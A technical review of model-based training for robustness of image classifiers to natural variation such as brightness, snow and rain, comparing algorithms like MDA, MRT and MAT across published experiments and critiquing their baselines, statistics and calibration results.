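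The paper also reports much lower accuracy in another experiment on a shift with the same name, where MRT with k = 10 scored 70.9 percent, compared with 82.6 percent here. The two experiments presumably used different settings, so comparisons within the table are more reliable than the absolute figures.

A better search can produce a worse classifier. Robey and colleagues suggest that extra steps let MAT find more challenging variation, whereas MRT solves the inner maximisation only roughly. The test images are ordinary bright photographs, not the hardest images that G can make. Training on those hardest images can lower test accuracy if they look unlike real photographs or no longer show a readable digit.

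They also note that random draws give more diverse settings because they cover the whole of Δ, whereas a gradient search that always starts at zero can keep finding similar ones. They recommend MRT or MDA when the data contain many different levels of variation, and MAT when there is a single difficult kind.

Random sampling also searches fairly well when δ has few coordinates. For SVHN, δ has two, and Δ is a square. Ten random points have a 65 percent chance of including at least one in the hardest tenth of the square, and fifty points have a 99.5 percent chance. In a square, the hardest tenth is likely to contain settings close to the worst one. That would not hold with thousands of coordinates, which may be why gradient search is much more important for norm-bounded perturbations. This explains why sampling can match gradient search, but not why it would beat it.

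Other experiments favour gradient search. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained each network five times and compared the best versions of MDA and MAT in the heaviest snow and rain. In snow, their accuracies did not differ significantly (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, −1.3 to 1.9 points). In rain, MAT was about four points more accurate, a difference that chance would produce less than 2 percent of the time. They write in their abstract that MDA performs comparably, without a statistically significant drop, which is true for snow but not for accuracy in rain.

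### Hybrids: better starting points for the search

If MAT's fixed starting point is a weakness, an obvious remedy is to start somewhere else. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024), in *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift (Student Abstract)*, introduced two algorithms that do this:

- MDAT draws one random δ for each image, as MDA does, and then takes T gradient steps from it.
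- MRAT draws k settings, as MRT does, and takes T gradient steps from the hardest.

MDAT is closer to ordinary PGD because it starts from a random point. MRAT should find the highest losses because it starts its search where MRT's ends.

The stronger search did not produce better classifiers in their first test, again on brightness in SVHN. On the brightest images, accuracy was 80.3 percent for MAT, 78.2 percent for MDAT and 76.9 percent for MRAT. The standard deviations across five runs were 0.2, 1.2 and 0.8 points, so MRAT's lower accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

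The hybrids did better in the later snow and rain experiments. They roughly matched MAT at light and moderate severities, but their advantage largely disappeared in the heaviest weather. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ranked all the methods on each test of accuracy and calibration, then averaged the reciprocals of the ranks, so a method that always ranked first would score 1. MAT led with 0.506, followed by a version of MRAT with 0.475. They concluded that the hybrids perform comparably to MAT but require more computation.

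The 2024 abstract also reports a test of selecting the worst draw without a learned G. AugMix-RT draws several random AugMix alterations of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. It scored 82.7 percent on the brightest images and plain AugMix scored 82.6 percent, so selection did not measurably improve accuracy. Selection may have made the network's confidence more realistic, since the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.8 to 5.8 percent, but the spread over the five runs was about as large as that difference.

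### Cost per batch

The procedures imply the following numbers of passes per image in a batch, counting forward and backward passes separately. The MRT count assumes that the software stores the generated images instead of regenerating the chosen one.

| Method | Classifier passes | Generator passes | Totals at typical settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 0 | 2 and 0 |
| MDA | 2k + 2 | k | 8 and 3 (k = 3) |
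| MRT | k + 4 | k | 14 and 10 (k = 10) |
| MAT | 2k + 4 | 2k + 1 | 24 and 21 (k = 10) |
| MDAT | 2T + 4 | 2T + 1 | 24 and 21 (T = 10) |
| MRAT | k + 2T + 4 | k + 2T + 1 | 34 and 31 (k = T = 10) |

The generator can take up most of the training time. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that MAT took longest to train, followed by MRT, MDA, norm-bounded PGD and standard training. Their MDA draws only one setting per image, which takes four classifier passes and one generator pass. Their PGD takes ten steps and also trains on the original image, which comes to 24 classifier passes. Since MDA was slower, one generator pass must have taken longer than about 20 classifier passes. The classifier in these experiments had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers. With a large classifier such as ResNet-50, the generator would account for a smaller share of the time.

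Some of this computation looks avoidable. G stays fixed, and MDA's draws don't depend on the classifier, so MDA could generate its images once and store them. MRT could also choose from a stored pool, but it would have to recompute the losses as the classifier changes. In MUNIT, the content code of an image doesn't depend on δ, so ten variations of one image need only one pass through the content encoder. MAT can reuse the content code too, but it can't use stored images because each step depends on the current classifier.

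The model-based algorithms also need more memory during training, because the graphics card has to hold several copies of each image. Robey and colleagues therefore halved the batch size for these algorithms on ImageNet. None of these methods requires extra computation or memory after training, since the deployed system runs only the classifier.

### Success on most variations

MDA weighs all draws equally, while the worst-case objective considers only the hardest setting. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes an objective in between, which requires the network to succeed on most variations of each image but allows failure on a small share ρ. The paper states the objective for additive changes x + δ and notes that the results extend to a general G.

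The method needs a probability distribution over Δ, such as the uniform one. An image counts as an error only if

P over δ of ( f(G(x, δ)) ≠ y ) > ρ

With ρ = 0.01, the network may misread an image under 1 percent of the settings without penalty. For a loss function such as cross-entropy, the objective becomes

min over w of E[ u(x, y) ]

where u(x, y) is the smallest number that the loss ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) exceeds with probability at most ρ. Suppose that a sign has 100 equally likely snow settings. The loss is 0.3 for 99 of them and 5.0 for the last, in which snow covers the sign completely. The worst-case loss is 5.0, but u is 0.3 when ρ = 0.01. The objective thus ignores an occasional unreadable image from G.

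The number u is hard to minimise directly, so the training algorithm uses an upper bound from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). This is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the settings:

CVaR = min over a of { a + E[ max(ℓ − a, 0) ] / ρ }

The derivative of this formula with respect to a is 1 − P(ℓ > a)/ρ, which is zero when the loss exceeds a with probability ρ. At that value of a, the second term is the average amount by which the losses in the worst settings exceed a, so adding a gives the average loss over those settings, which is the tail average.

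For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw M random settings for each image and compute the losses.
2. Raise a if more than a share ρ of the losses reach it, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Update w using only the draws whose loss exceeds a.

The inner problem is convex and has only one unknown per image, so it has no separate peaks where a search could get stuck. Solving it also requires no gradient with respect to δ, so G doesn't have to be differentiable.

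If we ignore the loss on the original images, this objective matches MDA at ρ = 1, where every draw counts equally, and MRT's selection by image at ρ = 1/M, where only the hardest of the M draws counts. For image 1 in the earlier example, with losses of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.6, the CVaR is 0.77 at ρ = 1, 1.05 at ρ = 2/3 and 1.5 at ρ = 1/3.

However, the CVaR bound averages over the worst share ρ of the settings, which the exact objective excludes. For the snow-covered sign, CVaR at ρ = 0.01 is 5.0, the same as the worst case. At ρ = 0.05 it falls to 1.24, because the average then includes four readable images as well as the unreadable one. If G sometimes destroys the label, this algorithm reduces the damage but doesn't remove it unless ρ is well above the share of bad images.

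Robey and colleagues also prove that allowing a few failures can almost eliminate the loss of accuracy that worst-case robustness causes. Their example has two classes of points, each with a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and perturbations of ℓ2 length up to ε. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the best linear classifier's probabilistic error and the lowest possible ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but the gap doesn't vanish when ρ is zero.

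A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the one direction that leads to the other class. In 3,072 dimensions, a random point in the ball of radius ε typically moves an image only about 2 percent of ε in that direction. This effect is weaker for natural variation, because its nuisance parameters have few dimensions. The figure is about 32 percent in eight dimensions and 50 percent in two.

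A second theorem shows that, for certain constructed problems, learning to withstand every perturbation takes many more training examples than standard learning, while learning to withstand most perturbations takes no more than standard learning. It does not show that image classification is one of these problems.

The experiments used ordinary norm-bounded changes to pixels. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the results included:

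| Training | Unaltered images | Correct under 99% of random changes | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random changes | 94.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The second column of figures gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99 percent of the random changes. Probabilistically robust training beat the best competing method on this measure by 5.7 points and kept nearly all the accuracy on unaltered images. Its lead was smaller on SVHN (1.8 points) and MNIST (0.2 points).

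The CIFAR-10 network had less than 1 percent accuracy against an attacker. This tradeoff may suit natural variation better than pixel tampering, because natural variation involves no attacker. But much depends on the distribution over Δ. If blizzards make up 1 percent of it, a network can fail in every blizzard and still meet the target at ρ = 0.01.

The 2022 paper leaves tests on natural shifts to future work. It reports that the algorithm takes considerably less computation than adversarial training, but the perturbations in that comparison take almost no computation to produce. With a learned G, every draw would need a pass through the generator.

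### Invariance as a constraint

MDA, MRT and MAT encourage a network to ignore natural variation by adding altered images to its training loss. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, make this a condition that the network has to satisfy. Their problem is domain generalisation, in which the training data come from several known domains and the network must work in a new one. For example, a classifier might learn to detect tumours in tissue images from a few hospitals and then have to work at another hospital. The aim is

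min over f, max over e of E[ ℓ(f(X_e), Y_e) ]

where e is a domain and X_e and Y_e are its images and labels. The adversary picks one domain for all images, whereas the earlier objective allows a different δ for each.

Two assumptions simplify the problem. The first is that a function G can turn images from a common underlying distribution into images from any domain e, so that G(X, e) has the same distribution as X_e. The second is that the domain affects only an image's appearance, not its relation to the label. Under these assumptions, f(G(X, e)) can replace f(X_e) in the formula.

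Now consider only classifiers that satisfy f(G(x, e)) = f(x) for every domain. Robey and colleagues call this property G-invariance. The loss of such a classifier on an image is the same in every domain, so the maximum over e disappears, leaving

min over f of E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for almost every x and every e

These strong assumptions imply that every domain has the same mix of labels, so each hospital would need the same share of cancerous images. A hospital with sicker patients violates this, and a G trained to match its images may add tumours, as discussed earlier for translations between unpaired scans.

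A neural network can't satisfy the equality exactly for every image, so the practical version allows a small average difference γ:

E[ D( f(x), f(G(x, e)) ) ] ≤ γ for every e

where D measures the difference between two outputs. A primal-dual method handles this constraint by giving it a price, ν, which changes during training:

1. Apply G to each image in the batch with a randomly chosen domain setting.
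2. Compute the average loss on the originals, L, and the average difference between the outputs for original and altered images, D̄.
3. Primal step: move the weights against the gradient of L + ν · D̄.
4. Dual step: replace ν with max(0, ν + η · (D̄ − γ)), where η is a step size.

Suppose γ is 0.1 and η is 0.5. If the outputs differ by 0.3 on average, ν rises by 0.1, and the next primal step puts more weight on invariance. Once the average difference falls below 0.1, ν falls too, and training shifts back toward accuracy. The user sets only how much the outputs may differ, and the algorithm finds the weight, whereas in MDA, MRT and MAT the user fixes the balance between original and altered images in advance through λ.

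Adjusting the penalty weight reaches exactly the right balance only for well-behaved problems, which neural network training is not. Robey and colleagues bound the resulting error in terms of the amount of data and how flexible the network is.

The constraint compares two outputs without using the altered image's label, but it is still vulnerable to a G that changes labels. If G turns a stop sign into a yield sign, the constraint pushes the network to give both images the same output.

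Robey and colleagues learn G from the training domains and report improvements of up to 30 percentage points over earlier domain generalisation methods, though typical gains are smaller. The benchmarks include the Camelyon17 tissue images and PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Improvements as large as 30 points would still be notable, because a large earlier study found that no domain generalisation method significantly outperformed carefully tuned standard training.

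They also report the best results on ColoredMNIST, where the correlation between a digit's colour and its label varies by domain. This breaks their second assumption, so the theory can't explain the success. A plausible reason is that changing the colours with G makes colour useless as a cue, so the network has to rely on the digit's shape.

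## How much accuracy the method recovers on shifted images

In the main comparison by Robey and colleagues, the best of the three model-based algorithms beat standard training by 13 to 40 percentage points on each of seven shifts, such as from dark to bright photographs or from clear to snowy ones. Two later studies from MIT Lincoln Laboratory also found gains over standard training, but in one of them simple image edits did about as well as a learned model G. Many of the results come from traffic signs with computer-generated weather, so their value depends partly on how closely that weather resembles real weather.

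### How CURE-TSR makes its weather

*CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset of about 2.2 million small pictures of 14 types of traffic sign. Some come from videos of Belgian streets and the rest from streets simulated in a video game engine. The researchers ran whole videos through Adobe After Effects, a film effects program, and then cut the signs out of the processed videos. The dataset covers 12 conditions, including snow, rain, haze, shadow, a dirty lens and loss of colour, each at five levels.

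Rain particles cover the whole scene and hide parts of the signs even at level 1. For haze, the researchers combined a partly transparent gradient with smoothing and changes in exposure, brightness and contrast. They positioned the gradient by hand in every frame to suggest depth, whereas the physical formula for haze uses the distance to each point. The original recording beneath these effects stays the same.

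OLIVES Lab's *CURE-TSR* download page calls the dataset's conditions synthetic. Later papers are less careful, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues describe the same snow and rain as "realistic natural corruptions". In an appendix, Robey and colleagues say that their MNIST, CURE-TSR and ImageNet experiments use artificial variation, and that only those on SVHN house numbers and German traffic signs use natural variation. They consider artificial variation an effective proxy for natural variation.

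The standard test has 3,334 real pictures for each condition and level. All the real pictures, for training and testing, come from 49 videos, so many of them presumably show the same sign from different distances. The results are therefore less certain than they would be with the same number of independent pictures.

Temel and colleagues also tried adding bad-weather pictures to the training set. They took the 20 largest pictures of each sign type and added versions with the various effects. Average accuracy fell by 0.45 percent, which they attribute to the originals already being in the training set. Adding altered simulator pictures that showed new signs and angles raised average accuracy by up to 2.9 percent, depending on the classifier.

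The effects apply to whole videos, not to individual pictures of signs, so they couldn't be used to alter more pictures in the same way. A learned G can add snow to any picture of a sign, and the snow can be different each time.

### Gains over standard training and domain adaptation

In their main comparison, Robey and colleagues used labelled images without the variation (domain A) and unlabelled images with it (domain B). They learned G from both domains, trained the classifiers on domain A and tested them on new images from domain B. Each classifier was a small convolutional network.

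One of the baselines was ADDA, a method for domain adaptation, which means adjusting a classifier to a new kind of image without new labels. ADDA works in three steps:

1. Train a feature extractor and a classifier on the labelled images from domain A.
2. Train a second feature extractor on domain B until a discriminator can't tell its features from those of domain A.
3. Classify images from domain B by feeding the new features into the original classifier.

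| Shift | Standard | Norm-bounded (PGD) | ADDA | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, dark to bright | 30.5% | 36.2% | 60.1% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 54.6% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 55.2% |
| German signs, dark to bright | 40.3% | 34.7% | 27.6% | 50.4% | 48.3% | 64.8% |
| German signs, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 14.7% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 55.1% |
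| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 53.0% | 16.1% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 50.9% | 49.2% | 72.5% | 70.0% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 62.3% | 16.5% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 75.3% |

MRT and MDA beat every baseline on every shift. MAT is less reliable: it was 14 points ahead of MRT on shifts in the brightness of German signs, but slightly worse than standard training on shifts in the contrast of house numbers. A developer usually has to choose an algorithm before seeing the test results, and choosing MRT would have gained between 10 and 40 points over standard training.

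Part of that gain comes from extra data, because standard and norm-bounded training used no images from domain B. ADDA, the only baseline that did, scored below standard training on six of the seven shifts and classified only about 16 percent of the signs correctly in snow and rain. Beating it is therefore weak evidence that the method outperforms domain adaptation in general. ADDA may have done poorly because matching two whole collections of features can pair the stop signs of one domain with the yield signs of the other, as unpaired translation can. Robey and colleagues ran a public implementation of ADDA and don't describe tuning it for each dataset.

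The first four rows use real photographs, which Robey and colleagues sorted with simple measures. Brightness is the average pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255, and a house number counts as dark below 60 and bright above 180. Contrast is the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values, and it counts as low below 80 and high above 190. Because contrast depends on only two pixel values, a single pixel can move a picture from the low group to the high one. A picture with values from 60 to 130 has a contrast of 70, but one white pixel would raise it to 195.

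The photographs are natural, but the gap between training and testing is artificial. The house-number dataset contains both dark and bright pictures, but Robey and colleagues withheld the bright ones from training, which is partly why standard training did badly.

The size of the gain also depends on the version of the experiment. Robey's thesis reports that on house-number images with shifted contrast, the baselines reached just over 30 percent accuracy and the best model-based methods reached nearly 60 percent, a gain of almost 30 points, compared with 18 in the table. The norm-bounded baseline in the thesis had a budget of 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels, while the one in the 2020 paper had a budget of 8 levels. Robey cautions that neither baseline was designed for natural variation and says he uses them because they are so common.

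### Harsher weather than G learned from

Pictures of light snow are easier to collect than pictures of a blizzard, so Robey and colleagues tested whether a model of mild weather also helps in severe weather. They learned the model, G, from CURE-TSR images at levels 0 and 2, trained with MRT on labelled images at level 0, and tested at levels 3 to 5. The baselines had an advantage because they trained on labelled images from both level 0 and level 2.

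| Condition | Standard, level 3 | Standard, level 5 | Norm-bounded, level 3 | Norm-bounded, level 5 | MRT, level 3 | MRT, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5% | 60.9% | 82.9% | 61.8% | 88.0% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 55.2% | 47.5% | 83.8% | 53.4% | 83.9% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 87.9% | 78.8% | 84.7% | 64.9% | 90.5% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 72.7% | 66.9% | 68.9% | 60.5% | 80.7% | 74.8% |

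At level 5, MRT was 8 to 17 points more accurate than the better of the two baselines. This is the strongest of the 2020 experiments because extra data can't explain the gain, since the baselines had the same level 2 images, with labels. MRT probably did better because G can produce a new version of each sign every time the network trains on it, while the baselines had a fixed set of altered images.

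The gains were smaller at level 3. In snow, MRT beat standard training by only 1.5 points, and in haze it beat norm-bounded training by 0.1 points.

Standard training's score of 55.2 percent in level 3 haze looks wrong, because norm-bounded training on the same labelled images scored 83.8 percent. In the earlier comparison, standard training scored 57.2 percent in haze without using any hazy images. Temel and colleagues also found that a similar small network kept fairly steady accuracy as haze increased. The 55.2 percent may come from one unlucky training run, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs for this table. The gain of nearly 23 points over standard training in the heaviest haze is therefore doubtful, and the 17-point gain over norm-bounded training is a safer estimate.

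Handling loss of colour shouldn't require a learned model, because a simple formula can turn a picture grey. But the experiment has no baseline trained on both coloured and grey versions of each sign. Temel and colleagues found that loss of colour did not affect classifiers that use only grey images.

### New classes, and a faulty baseline

In the ImageNet experiments, Robey and colleagues used ResNet-50, a much larger network, and tested it on ImageNet-C. They learned G, the model of natural variation, from images of ten classes and used fifty other classes for the classifier. Most domain adaptation methods can't handle this split because they need images from the test domain for the same classes the classifier uses.

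| Corruption | Standard | AugMix | MDA | AugMix, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.10% | 31.1% | 8.3% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.72% | 50.0% | 6.76% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.56% | 53.0% | 5.20% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% | 57.8% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% | 58.4% |

In the last column, an answer is correct if the right class is among the network's five most likely ones. MDA gained 9 to 26 points over standard training.

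The comparison with AugMix is much less informative, because AugMix did worse than random guessing on snow, contrast and brightness, whether it was allowed one guess or five. With fifty classes, one random guess would be right 2 percent of the time, and five would include the right class 10 percent of the time.

A score of 0.56 percent is too low to be bad luck. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a test on all of them would have 2,500 images for each corruption. Random guessing would get about 50 right, give or take 7, while 0.56 percent is 14. Brightness is also one of the mildest corruptions for ordinary networks. AugMix doesn't use G, so a single trained network could be tested on all five corruptions, and it would be very strange for that network to score 29 percent in fog and less than 1 percent on brighter images. A systematic error, such as mismatched class numbering,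 is more likely. Robey and colleagues used the public AugMix code with its default settings and treat the low scores as a weakness of AugMix.

That leaves two usable comparisons. AugMix did better in fog by 4.5 points and MDA did better in frost by 6.5 points, although MDA had an advantage because its G had learned from images of the test corruption.

The paper doesn't report accuracy on unaltered images of the fifty classes, so readers can't tell how much of each drop the corruption caused or whether MDA reduced accuracy in clear conditions. Robey and colleagues compare the scores with the roughly 80 percent that good networks reach on all of ImageNet, but those networks train on twenty times as many classes and far more images.

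### Two shifts at once

Robey and colleagues also tested their composed models on images with two shifts at once. No classifier had trained on real examples of the combination. For house numbers, they selected real photographs that had both shifts, and for ImageNet, they applied two ImageNet-C corruptions to each test image.

| Combination | Standard | MDA |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, bright and high contrast | 54.9% | 67.2% |
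| House numbers, bright and low contrast | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet, bright and snowy | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet, bright and foggy | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet, low contrast and foggy | 8.4% | 23.2% |

The largest gain was on washed-out images of house numbers, where standard training did little better than guessing among ten digits. The gains on bright images with snow or fog were much smaller.

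Standard training did much better on brightness and snow together (53.3 percent) than on snow alone (20.9 percent), probably because the single corruptions were stronger. The combined images use the corruptions at severity 1, the mildest, so the ImageNet results don't show how composed models would do on more severe combinations. Standard training is also the only baseline in this experiment, although AugMix would have been a natural choice because it already combines several alterations.

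### Simple edits as a rival

In their 2024 abstract, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared a learned model of brightness with the simplest alternative, brightening the training images with an ordinary software function, which none of the 2020 experiments had done. They trained on dark house numbers and tested at three levels of brightness, with five runs per method. For the model-based algorithms, they used a model G that Robey and colleagues had already trained.

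| Training | Dark | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |
| Norm-bounded (PGD) | 89.4% | 75.6% | 50.7% |
| Random brightness edits | 87.3% | 86.6% | 77.7% |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 86.9% | 82.6% |
| MDA | 83.9% | 84.8% | 78.4% |
| MRT | 86.3% | 85.2% | 79.8% |
| MAT | 87.7% | 85.9% | 80.3% |

On the brightest images, MAT recovered 36 points of accuracy over standard training, random brightness edits recovered 33, and AugMix recovered 38. AugMix's 2.3-point lead over MAT is only slightly larger than the 1.8-point standard deviation across AugMix's runs. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that learned variation made no noticeable difference compared with simple edits.

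The test favoured the simple edits because the PyTorch function that brightened the test images also produced the training images for the brightness edits and AugMix. G was trained on real dark and bright photographs, so the model-based networks had not been trained on this kind of brightening. They still came close, which is a good sign for learned variation. The order might be different on real bright photographs.

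The brightness function takes one line of code and almost no computing time, while a learned G needs its own dataset and training. The learned model did not do clearly better here, as it would have to do to justify the extra work for variation with a simple formula.

The group also tested changes in contrast, training with a quarter of the data, and training on MNIST digits before testing on house numbers. The abstract gives no figures for these tests, but it reports that the model-based methods beat standard and norm-bounded training and that no method was clearly best overall.

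### Snow and rain in five repeated runs

Snow has no such formula, so it should suit a learned G better. In January 2026, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested snow and rain on CURE-TSR, again with five runs per method. They trained the same small network as Robey and colleagues on 19,610 clear images. The table gives accuracy at severity 5 when G also worked at severity 5.

| Training | Snow | Rain |
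|---|---|---|
| Standard | under 70% | 57.9% |
| Norm-bounded (PGD) | under 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| MDA | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| MRT | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| MAT | 75.8% | 62.8% |

In heavy snow, the three model-based algorithms scored within half a percentage point of each other and clearly above the baselines. There was little left to gain in light snow, where norm-bounded training already reached 96.6 percent accuracy at severity 2 and the best hybrid algorithm reached 97.2 percent.

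When the networks trained on the heaviest rain, the gains in heavy rain were small. MDA was 1.3 points more accurate than standard training, and MAT was 4.9 points more. Training with milder rain, at severity level 2, raised accuracy in the heaviest rain to 66.1 percent for MDA and 70.2 percent for MAT. This agrees with the 2020 result that a G learned from level 2 images works well at level 5.

The paper doesn't explain why training on mild rain prepares a network better for heavy rain than training on heavy rain does. The heaviest rain may hide so much of each sign that G learns a poor translation or produces signs that nobody could read. Snow showed the opposite pattern, with MRT and one of the hybrids scoring 2 to 3 points higher at severity 5 when trained at that severity. A developer would need some labelled pictures of heavy weather to find out which severity to train on.

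AugMix again did suspiciously badly, scoring 28 points below standard training in heavy rain. The published method adds a term to the loss that makes the network give similar outputs for different versions of an image:

ℓ(x, y; w) + c · JS( f(x), f(x₁), f(x₂) )

Here x₁ and x₂ are two altered versions of x, c is a weight, and JS averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each of the three outputs and their mean. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left this term out so that every method would use the same kind of loss. That makes the alterations easier to compare, but they didn't test AugMix as its developers designed it. Wong and Kolter's AugMix network had also done worse than the published one. Given these problems and the faulty ImageNet scores, the published comparisons provide little evidence of how AugMix would do in bad weather when run properly.

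Martínez-Martínez and colleagues name other limits of their work, including a single dataset, two kinds of weather and a very small classifier. The pictures are also only 32 × 32 pixels. The ImageNet experiments suggest that larger networks benefit too, but they cover only MDA. In all these tests, the network assigns one label to each picture. Robey and colleagues leave tasks such as labelling every pixel of a street scene to future work.

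### Confidence as well as accuracy

A network that misreads a sign does less harm if it also reports low confidence, because the car can then slow down or rely on a map. Calibration is the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over groups b of (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

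where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. Suppose that a network makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95 percent and gets 80 percent of them right. It makes 400 more with an average confidence of 60 percent and gets 55 percent right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percent.

On the brightest house-number images in the 2024 tests, calibration error was 47.8 percent for standard training, 36.2 percent for norm-bounded training, 19.0 percent for random brightness edits, 7.8 percent for AugMix, 7.7 percent for MDA and 5.5 percent for MAT. Training on learned variation therefore gave clearly better calibration than random brightness edits, although the accuracies were close.

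Calibration was worse in bad weather. At severity 5, the calibration error in snow was about 20 percent for the model-based methods and 30 to 32 percent for the baselines. In rain, the error was 20 to 22 percent for the model-based methods, more than 30 percent for standard and norm-bounded training, and 54.6 percent for AugMix.

A calibration error of 20 percent is still large. If a network is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. In heavy snow, that comes to about 96 percent for the model-based networks, which misread nearly a quarter of the signs. It is also about 96 percent for a baseline at the top of the paper's reported range, with 65 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 31 percent. The model-based networks' better calibration in snow therefore seems to come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. Software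 that accepted any answer above 90 percent confidence would probably still accept many misread signs.

The researchers also checked whether MDA, the algorithm that needs the least compute, is as well calibrated as MAT. Using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both methods vary equally between runs, they found no significant difference in calibration error in snow (p = 0.59) or rain (p = 0.34). With only five runs per method, however, this isn't evidence that the two are equally well calibrated. The 95 percent confidence interval for rain extends from an error 2.2 points lower for MDA to one 5.4 points higher.

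Of the four tests of accuracy and calibration, only the one for MAT's lead in accuracy in heavy rain was significant at the 0.05 level, and that result is fragile. Its p-value of 0.016 is slightly above 0.0125, the threshold after a common correction for running four tests.

### When the test weather differs from the training weather

In most of these experiments, G learned from the same source of variation that later appeared in the test. For example, the same software produced the snow in G's training images and the snow on the CURE-TSR test signs, so the classifier might have learned to ignore that software's snow and little else. In 2021, Mintun and colleagues studied more generally how test results depend on the similarity between the training alterations and the test corruptions.

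Robey and colleagues came closest to separating the two when they learned G on one dataset and used it to train classifiers for another. In the first rows of the table, the images show digits, letters or clothing, with a blue background in training and a red one in testing.

| G learned from | Classifier's dataset and shift | Standard | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, background | 69.3% | 81.4% | 80.1% | 76.1% |
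| MNIST | Q-MNIST, background | 87.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| MNIST | E-MNIST, background | 63.5% | 86.1% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| MNIST | K-MNIST, background | 47.9% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| MNIST | USPS, background | 89.9% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| House numbers | MNIST-m, loss of colour | 76.1% | 77.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| German signs | CURE-TSR, bright to dark | 47.6% | 73.0% | 72.4% | 67.8% |
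| ImageNet and ImageNet-C | CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 59.4% | 62.2% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-C | CURE-TSR, dark to bright | 41.5% | 46.6% | 46.7% | 47.5% |

The snow result is the most useful because it can be compared directly with an earlier one. MDA raised accuracy from 52.0 to 74.5 percent with a G learned from CURE-TSR's own snow, but only to 62.2 percent with a G learned from ImageNet-C's snow. A little less than half of the gain remained after the change in rendering software and subject matter. Real snow differs from both kinds of rendered snow, so a gain of about ten points may be more realistic than one of 22, though a single experiment is weak evidence for either figure.

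The 25-point gain on darkened signs is less impressive than it looks, because a standard preprocessing step can do much of what a learned model of darkness does, without any additional training. Temel and colleagues found that darkening reduced their classifiers' accuracy by only a few percent, because they rescaled each image before classifying it. If darkening multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, dividing the image by its ℓ2 norm cancels that factor exactly.

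Training can also unintentionally improve accuracy in conditions similar to those it covers. Temel and colleagues added simulated pictures of signs to the training set, covering every condition except haze. Their small convolutional network still became 3.5 percent more accurate in haze, compared with an average of 2.2 percent over all twelve conditions. They point out that the haze effect includes smoothing and overexposure, which were also present in other training conditions. The new signs and viewing angles in the added pictures probably helped as well.

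*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of signs from around the world, warns that high accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to real driving. The published experiments with model-based training on snow and rain all use rendered weather, and none measures accuracy on signs photographed in a real snowstorm. Robey and colleagues say that few datasets contain labelled natural variation and call for researchers to build more.

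## Variation the model does not cover, and the alternatives

Model-based training prepares a network for the conditions that its model of variation, G, can produce. If G renders only snow, the training objective does not cover low sun, a cracked lens or mud on the sign, and a car will eventually meet conditions that nobody listed. How much this matters depends on how far robustness to one kind of variation carries over to others, and on whether another kind of training handles unlisted conditions better.

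### Carry-over from one distortion to another

Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on one distortion and tested them on others. These networks did slightly better on a few of the other distortions than a network trained on ordinary colour pictures, but worse elsewhere. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) describes their released data as covering twelve families of distortion, 16 object classes and about 83,000 human trials.

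The clearest failure was on noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel value, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. Both look like grain to a person, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other. Giving half the training images uniform noise and the other half a second distortion didn't generally help either.

Some robustness does carry over to corruptions absent from training. Wong and Kolter's networks, trained on twelve corruptions at once, also improved on Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. But the twelve included four other kinds of blur, so at least Gaussian blur was similar to corruptions the networks had trained on.

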